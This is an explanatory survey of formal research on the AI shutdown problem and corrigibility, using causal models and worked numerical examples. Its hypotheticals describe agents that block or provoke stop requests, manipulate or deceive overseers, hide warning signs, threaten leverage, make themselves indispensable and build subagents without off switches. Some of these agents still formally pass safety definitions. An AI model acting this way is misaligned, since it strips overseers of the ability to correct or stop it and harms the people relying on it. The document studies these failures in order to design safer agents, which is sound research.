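# Causal and Counterfactual Formulations of Obeying a Shutdown Instruction

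## The stop request and how causal diagrams describe it

A stop request is a human's instruction to an AI agent to shut down. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to achieve an objective, and its principal is the person who oversees it and may make the request. In the simplest case, the principal tells the agent to "do this task, but stop if I ask". Simple programs follow this instruction without trouble because they cannot affect whether the request comes. The difficulty starts with agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the principal out of the request, or building a second system without an off switch.

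Researchers have tried since at least 2015 to write down an objective under which a capable agent would do none of these things. One family of proposals uses causal models, which formally describe what causes what. With such a model, one can ask how an agent should plan, or how it would behave, if the request arrived from outside, regardless of what the agent had done to encourage or prevent it.

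### Blocking the request and provoking it

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again, either stopping or carrying on. If the programmers don't press the button, the agent receives whatever utility the task yields. If they do, it receives a fixed utility c for stopping and less than c for carrying on.

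A made-up example shows why the size of c matters so much. Suppose the finished task is worth 10 and the principal will ask the agent to stop with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of the task's value, the agent can either block the request, cutting its probability to 0.1, or provoke it, raising its probability to 0.9. An agent that leaves the principal alone expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, while one that blocks the request expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c.

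| Payoff for stopping (c) | Leave the principal alone | Block the request | Provoke the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

Blocking beats leaving the principal alone whenever c is below 7.75, and provoking does so whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any action that carries a utility penalty and makes the request less likely, some payoff is low enough to make the action worthwhile, and that for any such action that makes the request more likely, some payoff is high enough. The second result is perhaps more alarming, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

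A payoff for stopping between 7.75 and 10.25 works only because interfering carries a penalty. As that penalty falls towards zero, the range narrows to exactly 10, the value of the finished task. The right payoff can also change during the task. If the agent's prospects suddenly improve halfway through, it gains a new reason to block the stop request. Utility indifference, the earliest of the proposals, therefore adjusts the compensation so that stopping and continuing stay equal in value.

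Soares and colleagues hold that almost any objective gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could count against self-preservation. This is a fair objection to the claim about "almost any" objective, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, which requires only that the agent expects more from one answer than from the other and can easily affect which one it gets.

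Researchers also disagree about whether provoking a stop request is always bad. Thorstad drops the usual ban on it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further, recommending agents that aim at being shut down, because such an agent would stop if it escaped control instead of harming anyone. The paper accepts that these agents would have an incentive to manipulate people into stopping them, but calls the problem "not so serious". Much depends on how the agent provokes the request. Warning its principal of a fault and breaking something to get attention both make a request more likely, but only breaking something is a worry.

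### The four criteria of corrigibility

Shutdown is the bluntest kind of correction. The wider property is corrigibility: tolerating or assisting correction by one's overseers without manipulating them. Soares and colleagues give four minimum criteria for a corrigible agent:

1. It at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
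3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

An agent that did nothing would nearly meet this list. For the shutdown case, Soares and colleagues therefore add that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal objective, and they observe that this requirement is in tension with the fourth criterion. It is unclear how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping every system it builds easy to stop.

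Soares and colleagues reject the approach of adding penalties for deception, blocking the button and similar behavior. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to search for ways of doing so that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues want an agent in which this incentive never arises. Designing one requires a precise account of when an agent has an incentive to influence something, which causal diagrams provide.

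### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are utilities, the quantities the agent tries to maximize. The remaining nodes, called chance or structure nodes, represent everything else in the situation. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Arrows into a decision are called information links and show what the agent can observe when it chooses. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons and information links as dotted lines.

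The diagram shows only which things affect which. A structural causal influence model also specifies how. It gives every chance node and utility node a function that determines the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term for whatever the model leaves out. Decision nodes get no function, so the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns a choice to each thing it might observe. Once the policy is set, one can calculate the probability of any outcome. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

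*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a chatbot as its running example. The example is small enough to write out in full, and every variable except the utility is 0 or 1.

- L is whether the user really values the conversation, with even odds.
- M is the chatbot's first decision, whether to manipulate the user.
- H is the user's request. Without manipulation H = L, so a user who does not value the conversation asks the chatbot to stop (H=0). Manipulation flips the request.
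- O is the chatbot's second decision, whether to carry on (1) or stop (0), and S = O records whether it has in fact stopped (S=0).
- U = S(2L − 1) is the user's utility: 0 once the chatbot stops, +1 if it carries on with a user who values it, and −1 if it carries on with a user who does not.

A chatbot that does as the user asks without manipulating them gives an expected utility of 1/2. If it manipulates the user and then obeys, the expected utility is −1/2, because every instruction it follows is wrong.

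### Observing a request and imposing one

In a causal model, one can suppose that a variable X has the value x in two ways, by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning restricts attention to the cases in which X happened to take that value, with its usual causes left in place. An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X from outside and cuts it off from those causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as breaking the arrows that point into the variable. In the equations, X = x replaces the function for X, and every other function stays the same. The change then affects only variables downstream of X.

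Suppose a robot that sorts parcels overnight has a fault on one night in ten. The supervisor asks it to stop on 80 per cent of the nights with a fault, and on 5 per cent of the others by mistake. Stop requests then come on 12.5 per cent of nights, and the robot has a fault on 64 per cent of those. Conditioning on the request therefore raises the probability of a fault from 10 to 64 per cent, because the request is evidence about what caused it. Now suppose the request goes out tonight because of a coin toss instead of the supervisor's decision. The probability of a fault under do(H=0) is still 10 per cent, because the coin toss does not depend on whether the robot has a fault.

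The gap also appears when no request comes. Given that the supervisor stayed silent, the chance of a fault is about 2 per cent, whereas under do(H=1) it remains 10 per cent. A robot that planned its night by conditioning on silence would plan as if it hardly ever broke down. Soares and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their own analysis and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix it.

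Causal decision theorists already advise an agent to treat its own action as an intervention. The shutdown proposals are less usual because they have the agent treat someone else's action, the principal's request, as if it came from outside the system.

### The instrumental control incentive

With these tools it is possible to say what an incentive to influence something is. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher utility. Imagine that the agent could choose its decision D purely for the effect on X, while everything else D affects stayed as it was. If that choice would change the agent's expected utility, the incentive is present. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes (pa), if for every optimal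 policy

E[U with X set as D=d would have set it | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some alternative decision d. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual. X takes the value it would have had under d, and the rest of the world goes on responding to the decision the agent actually made. The concept is close to intention but not the same. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains, intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while the incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

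Using the figures from the table, and assuming the agent later obeys, we find that the best policy when c is 2 is to block, which has an expected value of 8.3. If the request instead came as often as it would have had the agent left the principal alone, and nothing else changed, the expected value would fall to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. Because the two values differ, the agent has an incentive to control the request under the definition.

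When c = 9, the best policy leaves the principal alone and has an expected value of 9.5. If the agent could get the effect of blocking without the penalty, its expected value would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. The agent therefore still has an incentive to block, and only the penalty deters it. At c = 10 the two expected values are equal and the incentive disappears.

The diagram is useful because often nobody knows such numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path, with all arrows pointing forward, from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is such a path, at least some choice of quantities produces an incentive, although a particular choice (c = 10, for instance) may not. Otherwise, no choice does. The test does not measure how strong an incentive is, and it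 relies on the diagram being correct, so somebody has to know what affects what. It also disregards side effects, since an optimal policy may systematically change X without any incentive to do so if nothing the agent values depends on X.

### The two-decision shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt give the stop request a standard diagram of its own. A shutdown problem in their sense is a model with one agent, two decisions and a causal path

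D1 → H → D2 → S → U

in which other variables may sit between these nodes or beside them. D1 is what the agent does before the principal answers. H is the request, and H=0 means that the principal asks for shutdown. D2 is the agent's response. S is whether the agent, together with every agent it has created, has in fact stopped, with S=0 meaning that it has. U is the human's utility, which need not be the quantity the agent optimises. The zero point of U stands for a neutral outcome, and Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if it gives the human at least that much in expectation.

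The request is a chance node, so the model allows the principal to use any rule, sensible or not, to decide what to ask based on what they see. The diagram includes only one request, but this matters little because one can redraw it at each moment of a longer interaction, with D1 representing everything the agent has done so far.

One reason to model shutdown separately from the agent's decision at D2 is that the decision may come too late. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a building site and writes the software for the heavy machinery. If at D1 it did not bother to make the machines respond to a stop request, then at D2 it can obey in good faith and switch itself off while the cranes keep moving. A model that treated obeying and stopping as one event could not record this failure at D1, and would leave out the fourth criterion of corrigibility. The separation also covers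 the opposite case, in which the principal cuts the power and the agent stops regardless of what it chose at D2.

A single node for S leaves open the hard question of what counts as having stopped. A machine that freezes as soon as the request arrives may endanger people nearby, and directly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Carey and Everitt suggest that shutdown should ideally mean that the agent stops influencing the world and hands back control responsibly, which is more a goal than a test of whether it has stopped. They still use this diagram to define obedience, vigilance and caution, their three conditions for safe shutdown.

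### Taking the arrow out of the objective

Suppose the agent optimises a reward R that depends on whether it keeps running. The diagram then contains the path D1 → H → D2 → S → R, from the first decision through the request to the reward. The graphical test covers one decision, and this problem has two. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reduce the problem to a single decision by holding fixed the policy the agent expects to follow later. The test then allows an incentive on H.

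The proposals all respond to this by removing the arrow from D1 to H in the model the agent uses to score its plans. In the real world, the agent's conduct still affects what the principal asks for, but in the model the request comes, or fails to come, regardless of what the agent did. In the running example, if the chance of a request is fixed at one half for every action, leaving the principal alone scores 5 + 0.5c and either kind of interference scores 4.5 + 0.5c. Leaving the principal alone scores higher for every value of c, so nobody has to tune the payoff to keep the agent from interfering.

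The altered objective has a drawback. Thorstad restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button is not pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it. One assumption is that a higher chance of a better prospect is better. An agent with the altered objective violates this assumption exactly when its own actions change the chance of a shutdown request, because it plans with a model of the world that it may have every reason to think is false.

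Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained in this way may still systematically affect the protected variable as a side effect of pursuing something else, even though it has no incentive to influence that variable. For example, if the most productive way to sort parcels also keeps the supervisor too busy to notice a fault, the altered objective gives the robot no reason to avoid that method. The objective must also make stopping worthwhile once the request has come, because an agent that regards the request as beyond its influence can still ignore it at D2.

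## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent with no reason to influence a stop request may still ignore it, and a human may ask an obedient agent to stop at the wrong times. Carey and Everitt therefore define safe shutdown by what the agent does and how the human fares, not by the agent's objective. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it satisfies obedience, vigilance and caution, and they prove that any such policy gives the human at least the neutral level of expected utility.

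### The three conditions

The probabilities and expected values below assume that the agent follows its actual policy, which covers both what it does before the principal answers (D1) and how it responds (D2). The parents of H, written pa(H), are all the information the principal has when deciding whether to ask for a stop. U₀ is the utility the human would get if an intervention stopped the agent after it had acted at D1.

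- Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If an intervention imposes the request, the agent and every agent it has created stop with probability one.
- Vigilance: if E[U | pa(H)] < E[U₀ | pa(H)], then H=0. The principal asks for a stop whenever, on what they can see, stopping is better than letting the agent go on.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Stopping the agent would leave the human with at least the neutral level of expected utility.

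Vigilance describes the principal, so it needs rewording to serve as a condition on the agent. Carey and Everitt introduce a variable C, which is 0 when the principal is vigilant and 1 otherwise, and say that a policy ensures vigilance if P(C=0) = 1. This means the principal must ask the agent to stop if stopping would be better, in every situation the policy can lead to.

The conditions allow more shutdowns than necessary. A vigilant principal may request shutdown more often than needed, and an obedient agent may shut down without being asked. An agent that always shuts down immediately meets all three conditions, provided that shutting down does no harm. The definition therefore sets a lower bound on the human's welfare but does not require the agent to be useful. Soares and colleagues made usefulness a separate requirement.

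The expected values in the vigilance condition depend on the true probabilities, not on the principal's beliefs. Suppose an agent has fooled its principal into thinking all is well. If shutting down would be better on average across all the cases that look the same to the principal, a principal who doesn't give the shutdown instruction is not vigilant, even if that decision seemed reasonable.

### Three ways to lose the same amount

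Suppose a company lets an agent run its purchasing, and a manager reviews the orders every evening. With probability 0.6 the manager sees good signs, and letting the agent continue is worth +10 to the company. With probability 0.4 the manager sees bad signs, such as large orders from unknown suppliers, and letting it continue is worth −20. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases.

A vigilant manager asks the agent to stop after seeing the bad signs, and an obedient agent then stops, so the company expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the manager misses every bad sign, or asks at the right times but the agent ignores the request, the company expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

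Caution addresses a less obvious failure. Suppose the agent has spent its first weeks making itself indispensable, perhaps by converting the supplier records into a form that only it can read, and stopping it now costs the company 30. The manager still notices every bad sign, and the agent would still stop if asked. But continuing at −20 is better than stopping at −30, so a vigilant manager never needs to ask, and the company again expects −2. Asking on the bad evenings would lower the expected total to 6 − 12 = −6.

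| Case | Good signs (0.6) | Bad signs (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| The manager misses the bad signs | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| The agent ignores the request | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Stopping costs 30, so the manager never asks | +10 | −20 | −2 |

The indispensable agent is obedient and vigilant but not cautious, because its E[U₀] is −30. Carey and Everitt added the caution condition to rule out agents like this.

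They describe a cautious agent as one that can "always" be shut down without disutility, but the formula requires this only on average across situations. Suppose 60% of evenings are good, and stopping the purchasing agent gives the company a utility of 20 on good evenings and −30 on bad ones. The average is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0, so the agent counts as cautious. A vigilant manager stops it on good evenings and lets it run on bad ones, when running gives −20. The company's expected utility is then 12 − 8 = 4, but on bad evenings it has to leave a harmful agent running because stopping it would be worse.

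### Why obedience is stated with an intervention

A simpler definition of obedience would look at the requests the principal actually makes and check that the agent stops each time. Carey and Everitt use this idea for a weaker condition, obedience on distribution:

P(S≠0, H=0) = 0

The condition means that the agent shuts down whenever the principal asks it to. A policy that satisfies this condition, ensures vigilance and is cautious is weakly shutdown instructable. Every fully instructable policy is also weakly instructable, because imposing a shutdown request that the principal makes anyway does not change the outcome.

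The reverse does not hold. Suppose the purchasing agent stops when asked on a bad evening but would treat a request on a good evening as a mistake and carry on. Its manager asks only on bad evenings, so it never disobeys and passes the weak test. Under do(H=0), however, the request arrives on both good and bad evenings, and the agent stops with probability 0.4 instead of 1.

An agent can also pass the weak test by preventing all requests. If the purchasing agent locks the manager out of the system, there are no requests for it to disobey, and the conditional probability P(S=0 | H=0) is undefined because H=0 never happens. The agent would still fail the vigilance condition, because no request would come on bad evenings. But the definition of obedience should rule out such a plain case of disobedience by itself, and it does when written with do(H=0).

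The weak version is enough for the company's expected utility, because the agent that would ignore requests on good evenings still earns the full 6 as long as the manager behaves as described. The two versions differ when the manager has a new reason to stop. If the company is about to be sold and the new owner wants all purchasing frozen, the manager may ask for a stop on a good evening, and this agent will carry on. Carey and Everitt defend their strict definition by arguing that if the agent would disobey even occasionally, in situations that never normally arise, then there are possible worlds in which the human suffers because they cannot control the agent.

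Obedience also makes no exception for circumstances when stopping would be a bad idea. Thorstad prefers to state the shutdown problem relative to specified circumstances, since different circumstances may call for different shutdown behavior. In Carey and Everitt's model, any such exception has to go into the definition of S. For instance, an agent landing an aircraft could count as having stopped once it has handed the controls to a pilot. This keeps the condition simple, but whether an agent counts as obedient then depends heavily on how stopping is defined.

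### The proof that the human benefits

Carey and Everitt's main guarantee is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof is short. Let A be the set of situations pa(H) that can actually arise and in which stopping is better for the human than what the policy leads to:

E[U | pa(H)] < E[U₀ | pa(H)]

1. By vigilance, the principal asks for a stop in every situation in A.
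2. By obedience, the agent stops with probability one when an intervention imposes the request. An average of probabilities can equal one only if each of them does, so this holds within every situation that can arise. Where the principal asks anyway, imposing the request makes no difference, so the agent really does stop in every situation in A.
3. If the agent stops anyway, imposing the stop makes no difference either. Within A, therefore, E[U | pa(H)] = E[U₀ | pa(H)].
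4. Outside A, E[U | pa(H)] ≥ E[U₀ | pa(H)], by the definition of A.
5. The human therefore does at least as well in every situation as they would if an intervention stopped the agent. What the principal sees comes before the stop, so stopping doesn't change how likely each situation is. Averaging over the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀].
6. By caution, E[U₀] ≥ 0, and so E[U] ≥ 0.

The third step implies that A is empty under a shutdown instructable policy. A contains only situations in which stopping would be better than what actually happens, but the proof finds the two equal there, and no situation can satisfy both. They are equal because E[U | pa(H)] already includes the agent's response to the request. On a bad evening when the manager asks and the agent stops, the actual outcome and an imposed stop are both worth 0. Stopping would be better than the actual outcome only if the manager failed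 to ask or the agent failed to obey.

It also follows that an agent can make up for an inattentive principal. If the purchasing agent stops unprompted whenever the manager has not looked at the orders, then there is no bad evening on which stopping would have been better, and the manager counts as vigilant without doing anything. This is what the formula requires, although "ensuring vigilance" is a slightly misleading name for it.

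The proof uses obedience only where the human actually requests shutdown, so weakly instructable policies are beneficial too. It uses caution only in the last step. Without caution, the other two conditions still guarantee that the human does at least as well as by stopping the agent, but in the case of the indispensable purchasing agent, this only means getting −2 instead of the −30 that would result from stopping it.

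Finally, the guarantee holds only on average, so a human may do very badly on a particular occasion under a shutdown instructable policy. Carey and Everitt assume that U already reflects any dislike the human has of such risks.

### The chatbot that respects and obeys

Carey and Everitt illustrate the definition with the chatbot introduced earlier, whose user either values the conversation (L=1) or does not (L=0). The policy of not manipulating the user and doing as they ask, which has an expected utility of 1/2, is one that Carey and Everitt call "respect-obey". All three conditions are easy to check:

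- If an intervention sets H=0, the chatbot stops (S=0), so it is obedient.
- A user with L=0 would lose 1 if the conversation went on, and asks the chatbot to stop. A user with L=1 gains 1 from continuing and has no need to ask. The user is therefore vigilant in both cases.
- Setting S=0 makes U equal to 0 whatever L is, so the chatbot is cautious.

The chatbot that manipulates the user and then obeys has an expected utility of −1/2. It is still obedient, because it would stop if an intervention imposed the request, and still cautious, because stopping is worth 0. It is not vigilant, because a user who does not value the conversation no longer asks it to stop. Both policies would get a perfect score on a test that checked only whether the chatbot follows instructions.

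Obedience, vigilance and caution are together sufficient but not necessary for the human to benefit. A chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask disobeys every instruction, but it also achieves 1/2 because the two reversals cancel out.

### Comparison with the four criteria of corrigibility

Shutdown instructability is meant to be a version of corrigibility precise enough to prove things about. Carey and Everitt compare it with the four criteria of Soares and colleagues, three of which it fits fairly well. Obedience guarantees that the agent assists with being turned off (criterion 1). It also requires that the request leads to shutdown, so the agent cannot leave a broken stop mechanism unrepaired (criterion 3). Because S=0 means that the agent and every agent it created have stopped, an agent that builds others without an off switch is disobedient (criterion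 4). The building-site agent is one example, because it switches itself off but never made its cranes respond to a stop request.

The definition matches the criteria less closely than this suggests, because it covers only shutdown, while the criteria cover correction in general. The first criterion also covers attempts to alter the agent, and the third covers all kinds of safety measures. An agent that stopped whenever asked but resisted any change to its goals could still be shutdown instructable.

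The definition also does not address provoking a request, which Soares and colleagues wanted to prevent. If the purchasing agent faked bad signs every evening so that the manager always stopped it, the company would get 0, and the agent would still satisfy the definition. But if the agent placed ruinous orders to get the manager's attention, the loss would remain after the stop, and the agent would fail on caution once E[U₀] fell below zero.

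A deeper difference concerns intentions. The second criterion forbids *attempts* to manipulate or deceive, and Soares and colleagues formalize their criteria in terms of what the agent's utility function gives it an incentive to do. Carey and Everitt look only at behavior and its consequences. Their definition is easier to test because testers don't need to see the agent's internals or assume that it maximizes anything. To check obedience, a tester could send stop requests at random moments and see whether everything stops.

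The drawback is that an agent may pass because it had no opportunity to do otherwise. If the purchasing agent would lock the manager out but lacks the necessary permissions, its behavior may meet all three conditions. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, since a sufficiently capable one might find a way they had overlooked. Strictly speaking, giving the agent new permissions creates a new shutdown problem, and the earlier result does not show how the agent will behave in it.

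### Which manipulation the definition rules out

Carey and Everitt's main worry about manipulation is that a powerful agent might avoid shutdown by threatening or deceiving the human, or by withholding information. They argue that an agent cannot do these things if it is cautious and ensures vigilance. Suppose the purchasing agent threatens to destroy the supplier records if the manager stops it. If the threat is real, stopping the agent would harm the company, so the agent is not cautious. If the threat is a bluff that keeps the manager from asking it to stop on bad evenings, the agent does not ensure vigilance. It also does not ensure vigilance if it disguises the bad signs and the manager lets it run, because the company would then expect −2 when stopping would have given 0.

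Other kinds of manipulation remain possible. The agent can influence the human's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown, provided that it does enough good to outweigh the harm, since otherwise a vigilant human would ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An agent might even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

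The same allowance weakens the claim about deception and withheld information. If bad evenings in the example have a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, an honest agent with a vigilant manager is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the company. If the agent instead hides the bad signs, every evening looks the same to the manager. Continuing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, which is better than stopping, so a vigilant manager has no need to ask the agent to stop. The agent would stop if asked, and stopping would do no harm. It therefore meets all three conditions, even though it hid information to avoid being shut down and left the company 6 worse off on average.

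The definition therefore excludes only deception that leaves the human worse off than if they had stopped the agent. This guarantee is useful, but a person who learned that their purchasing system had been hiding suspicious orders would probably not be satisfied with it.

### A joint property of the agent and its principal

Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is relative to a particular human and interaction, so examining the agent alone cannot establish it. The same purchasing agent is shutdown instructable under a manager who checks its orders carefully but not under one who approves them unread. A developer who tested the agent with attentive managers therefore could not promise that it would be shutdown instructable for a customer whose managers are overworked.

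This gives the agent, or whoever designs it, some responsibility for how well the principal is informed. A principal who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always asking for a stop, but the company then gets 0 instead of 6. Carey and Everitt point out that a principal who knows more about what the agent will do can remain vigilant with fewer requests. They suggest that it might help to have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, to train the agent to spell out a plan's consequences, or to detect lying with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. For caution, they suggest penalties that favor actions with small or reversible effects, since these penalties do not require exact knowledge of what the human values.

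None of these methods comes with a proof that the principal will be vigilant with probability one. Carey (2024) calls this an open problem in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, since there is still no theory of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know. Progress has also been uneven, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a method for constructing goals under which an agent accepts shutdown and other updates, deals with obedience but leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal that it transforms.

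An occasional lapse matters more when the stakes are higher. If the manager misses a fraction m of the bad signs, the company's expected payoff is 6 − 8m, which stays positive until the manager misses three quarters of them. If a bad evening costs 1,000 instead of 20, the expected payoff is 6 − 400m, and missing 1.5 per cent of the bad signs eliminates the benefit. Requiring perfect vigilance seems excessive for a purchasing agent, but much less so for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

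Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the three conditions to the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off, and neither side sees the whole situation. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent in this game. The purchasing agent with the inattentive manager is corrigible but not beneficial, because it does nothing to resist correction and the company loses money. The chatbot that reverses its user's instructions shows that an agent can also benefit the human without being corrigible.

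Nayebi's design ranks deference to the human above every other goal, which ensures obedience. To show that the human also benefits, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's proof. The assistant has no earlier move in the one-round game that it could use to make itself indispensable, so caution becomes an assumption about the game instead of a requirement on the agent. Nayebi also bounds the human's expected loss when the assistant has learned its goals imperfectly. If vigilance and caution still hold, this loss is at most the largest possible task utility multiplied by the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies, or causes side effects that the design penalizes.

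Nayebi objects that Carey and Everitt's approach has limited practical use because it assumes access to an explicit measure of human utility. The objection applies to vigilance and caution, which refer to what is truly good for the human, but not to obedience, which requires only a definition of shutdown. Nayebi's agent can likewise defer to the human without knowing their utility, but the proof that the human benefits still depends on vigilance and caution, and therefore on the same measure.

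## Obeying the request or anticipating it: shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Shutdown instructability depends on the principal continuing to monitor the agent. When the manager in the purchasing example goes on holiday, nobody tells the agent to stop on bad evenings, and an agent that only follows instructions earns the company −2 an evening instead of 6. An agent that recognized bad evenings and stopped by itself would still earn 6. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned, because it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asked. They connect the idea with proposals for AI systems that act on their overseer's values without waiting for instructions, such as "fiduciary" AI, which would look after a person's interests much as a trustee does.

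### Stopping without being asked

A policy is shutdown aligned if, in every situation pa(H) that can arise,

E[U | pa(H)] < E[U₀ | pa(H)] implies P(S=0 | pa(H)) = 1.

The left-hand side, which here requires the agent to stop, also appears in the definition of vigilance, where it requires the human to ask for a stop. The agent may also stop more often than it needs to.

The left-hand side can never be true under an aligned policy, just as it can't under an instructable one, because forcing the agent to stop changes nothing when it is certain to stop anyway. Alignment means that, given what the human can see, stopping the agent would never have been better than what it actually does.

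Under an aligned policy, the human never fails to make a needed request, so vigilance holds automatically. A shutdown instructable policy is therefore an aligned policy that is also obedient and cautious.

Carey and Everitt prove that every instructable policy is aligned, and that every aligned and cautious policy is beneficial. The second proof is nearly the same as the one for instructability. That proof used vigilance and obedience only to show that the agent stops whenever it should, which alignment already assumes.

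The drawback is that the agent has to know when stopping is better for the human. In practice it would infer this from earlier interactions or other data. If it infers wrongly, it is not required to listen to a person who tries to correct it.

### Manipulate and invert

The chatbot example shows that shutdown alignment can leave the user with little control. Under the policy that Carey and Everitt call "manipulate-invert", the chatbot manipulates the user, which flips the request, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. A user who values the conversation (L=1) asks the chatbot to stop, and it carries on, for a utility of +1. A user who does not value it (L=0) asks the chatbot to carry on, and it stops, for a utility of 0.

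The expected utility is 1/2, the same as with a chatbot that respects and obeys the user. The policy is aligned, because the chatbot stops for every user who would be better off without it. It is also cautious, because stopping the chatbot does the user no harm. It meets the formal definition of vigilance, although the chatbot has tricked both users into saying the opposite of what they mean. It fails only on obedience, because under do(H=0) the chatbot continues with probability 1.

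The good result depends on the manipulation working. If users see through it and ask for what they really want, the same policy stops for those who value the conversation and continues with those who don't, so its expected utility is −1/2.

### When an aligned agent has to listen

Manipulate-invert works because the chatbot can infer the user's values perfectly from the distorted request. An agent without such knowledge may be able to be aligned only by letting the human give an accurate instruction and following it. Carey and Everitt formalize this idea by proving that a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it meets four conditions.

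- **No indiscriminate shutdown**, P(S=0) ≠ 1. An agent that always stops is aligned without paying any attention to the human, so the theorem sets it aside.
- **The agent's decision settles shutdown**, D2 = S. Otherwise something else could do the stopping. If a bank froze the company's payments on exactly the bad evenings, the purchasing agent could ignore every request and still be aligned. An overcautious request on a good evening would then have no effect.
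- **Uncertainty about the human's values.** If the human asks for a stop, or fails to ask when they should, then as far as the agent can tell, stopping may be the better option. Manipulate-invert meets the other three conditions and fails this one, because after a stop request the chatbot is certain that the user values the conversation.
- **Caution**, E[U₀] ≥ 0. Weak instructability includes caution, and alignment does not supply it. The indispensable purchasing agent is aligned, since stopping it is always worse than letting it run.

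Suppose an aligned agent has just received a stop request. Because it is uncertain, there is some chance that continuing would be worse for the human than stopping. Alignment requires it to stop with probability one in every situation where continuing would be worse. It cannot tell those situations from the others, so it has to stop whenever it has its current observations. Since its decision determines whether it stops, it does stop.

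A small change to the chatbot shows how demanding this is. Suppose manipulation flips the request only nine times in ten. After a stop request, the manipulative chatbot can be 90 per cent sure that the user values the conversation, so carrying on has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Manipulating users and then doing the opposite of what they ask still earns 0.4 overall. But the policy is no longer aligned, because it carries on with one in ten of the users who don't value the conversation. A chatbot that manipulates in this way can be aligned only if it always stops, whether the user asks it to stop or continue, and the first condition forbids that. The remaining option is to obey the user without manipulating them.

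The formula for uncertainty in the published theorem is stronger than this explanation. If a stop request is possible, the formula requires some chance that stopping is better after *every* observation the agent might make, even when the agent observes that the user has just asked it to continue. An aligned agent would then have to stop on every observation, contrary to the first condition. Read literally, the theorem covers only agents that never receive a stop request. Applying the uncertainty condition separately to each observation, as in the argument above, fixes this and matches Carey and Everitt's verbal description.

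Shutdown alignment implies only weak instructability, because alignment concerns the situations that actually arise and the requests people actually make in them. For example, the purchasing agent that would dismiss a request on a good evening is aligned but only weakly instructable.

### What happens if the human changes their mind

One test of whether people control a system is what it would do if they changed their minds. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a property of this kind, called non-obstruction, and suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Michael Dennis, another researcher, conjectured in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt restate both ideas in terms of causal models to test them.

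They first say that a policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

E[U] ≥ E[U₀],

so that the human expects to do no worse than if an intervention stopped the agent. They then describe a change of mind by a pair of replacements. One, written gᵁ, replaces the function that determines the human's utility. The other, gᴴ, replaces the function that determines what they request. Somebody who comes to like the chatbot, for example, gets a new utility function and may also stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such pairs if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them.

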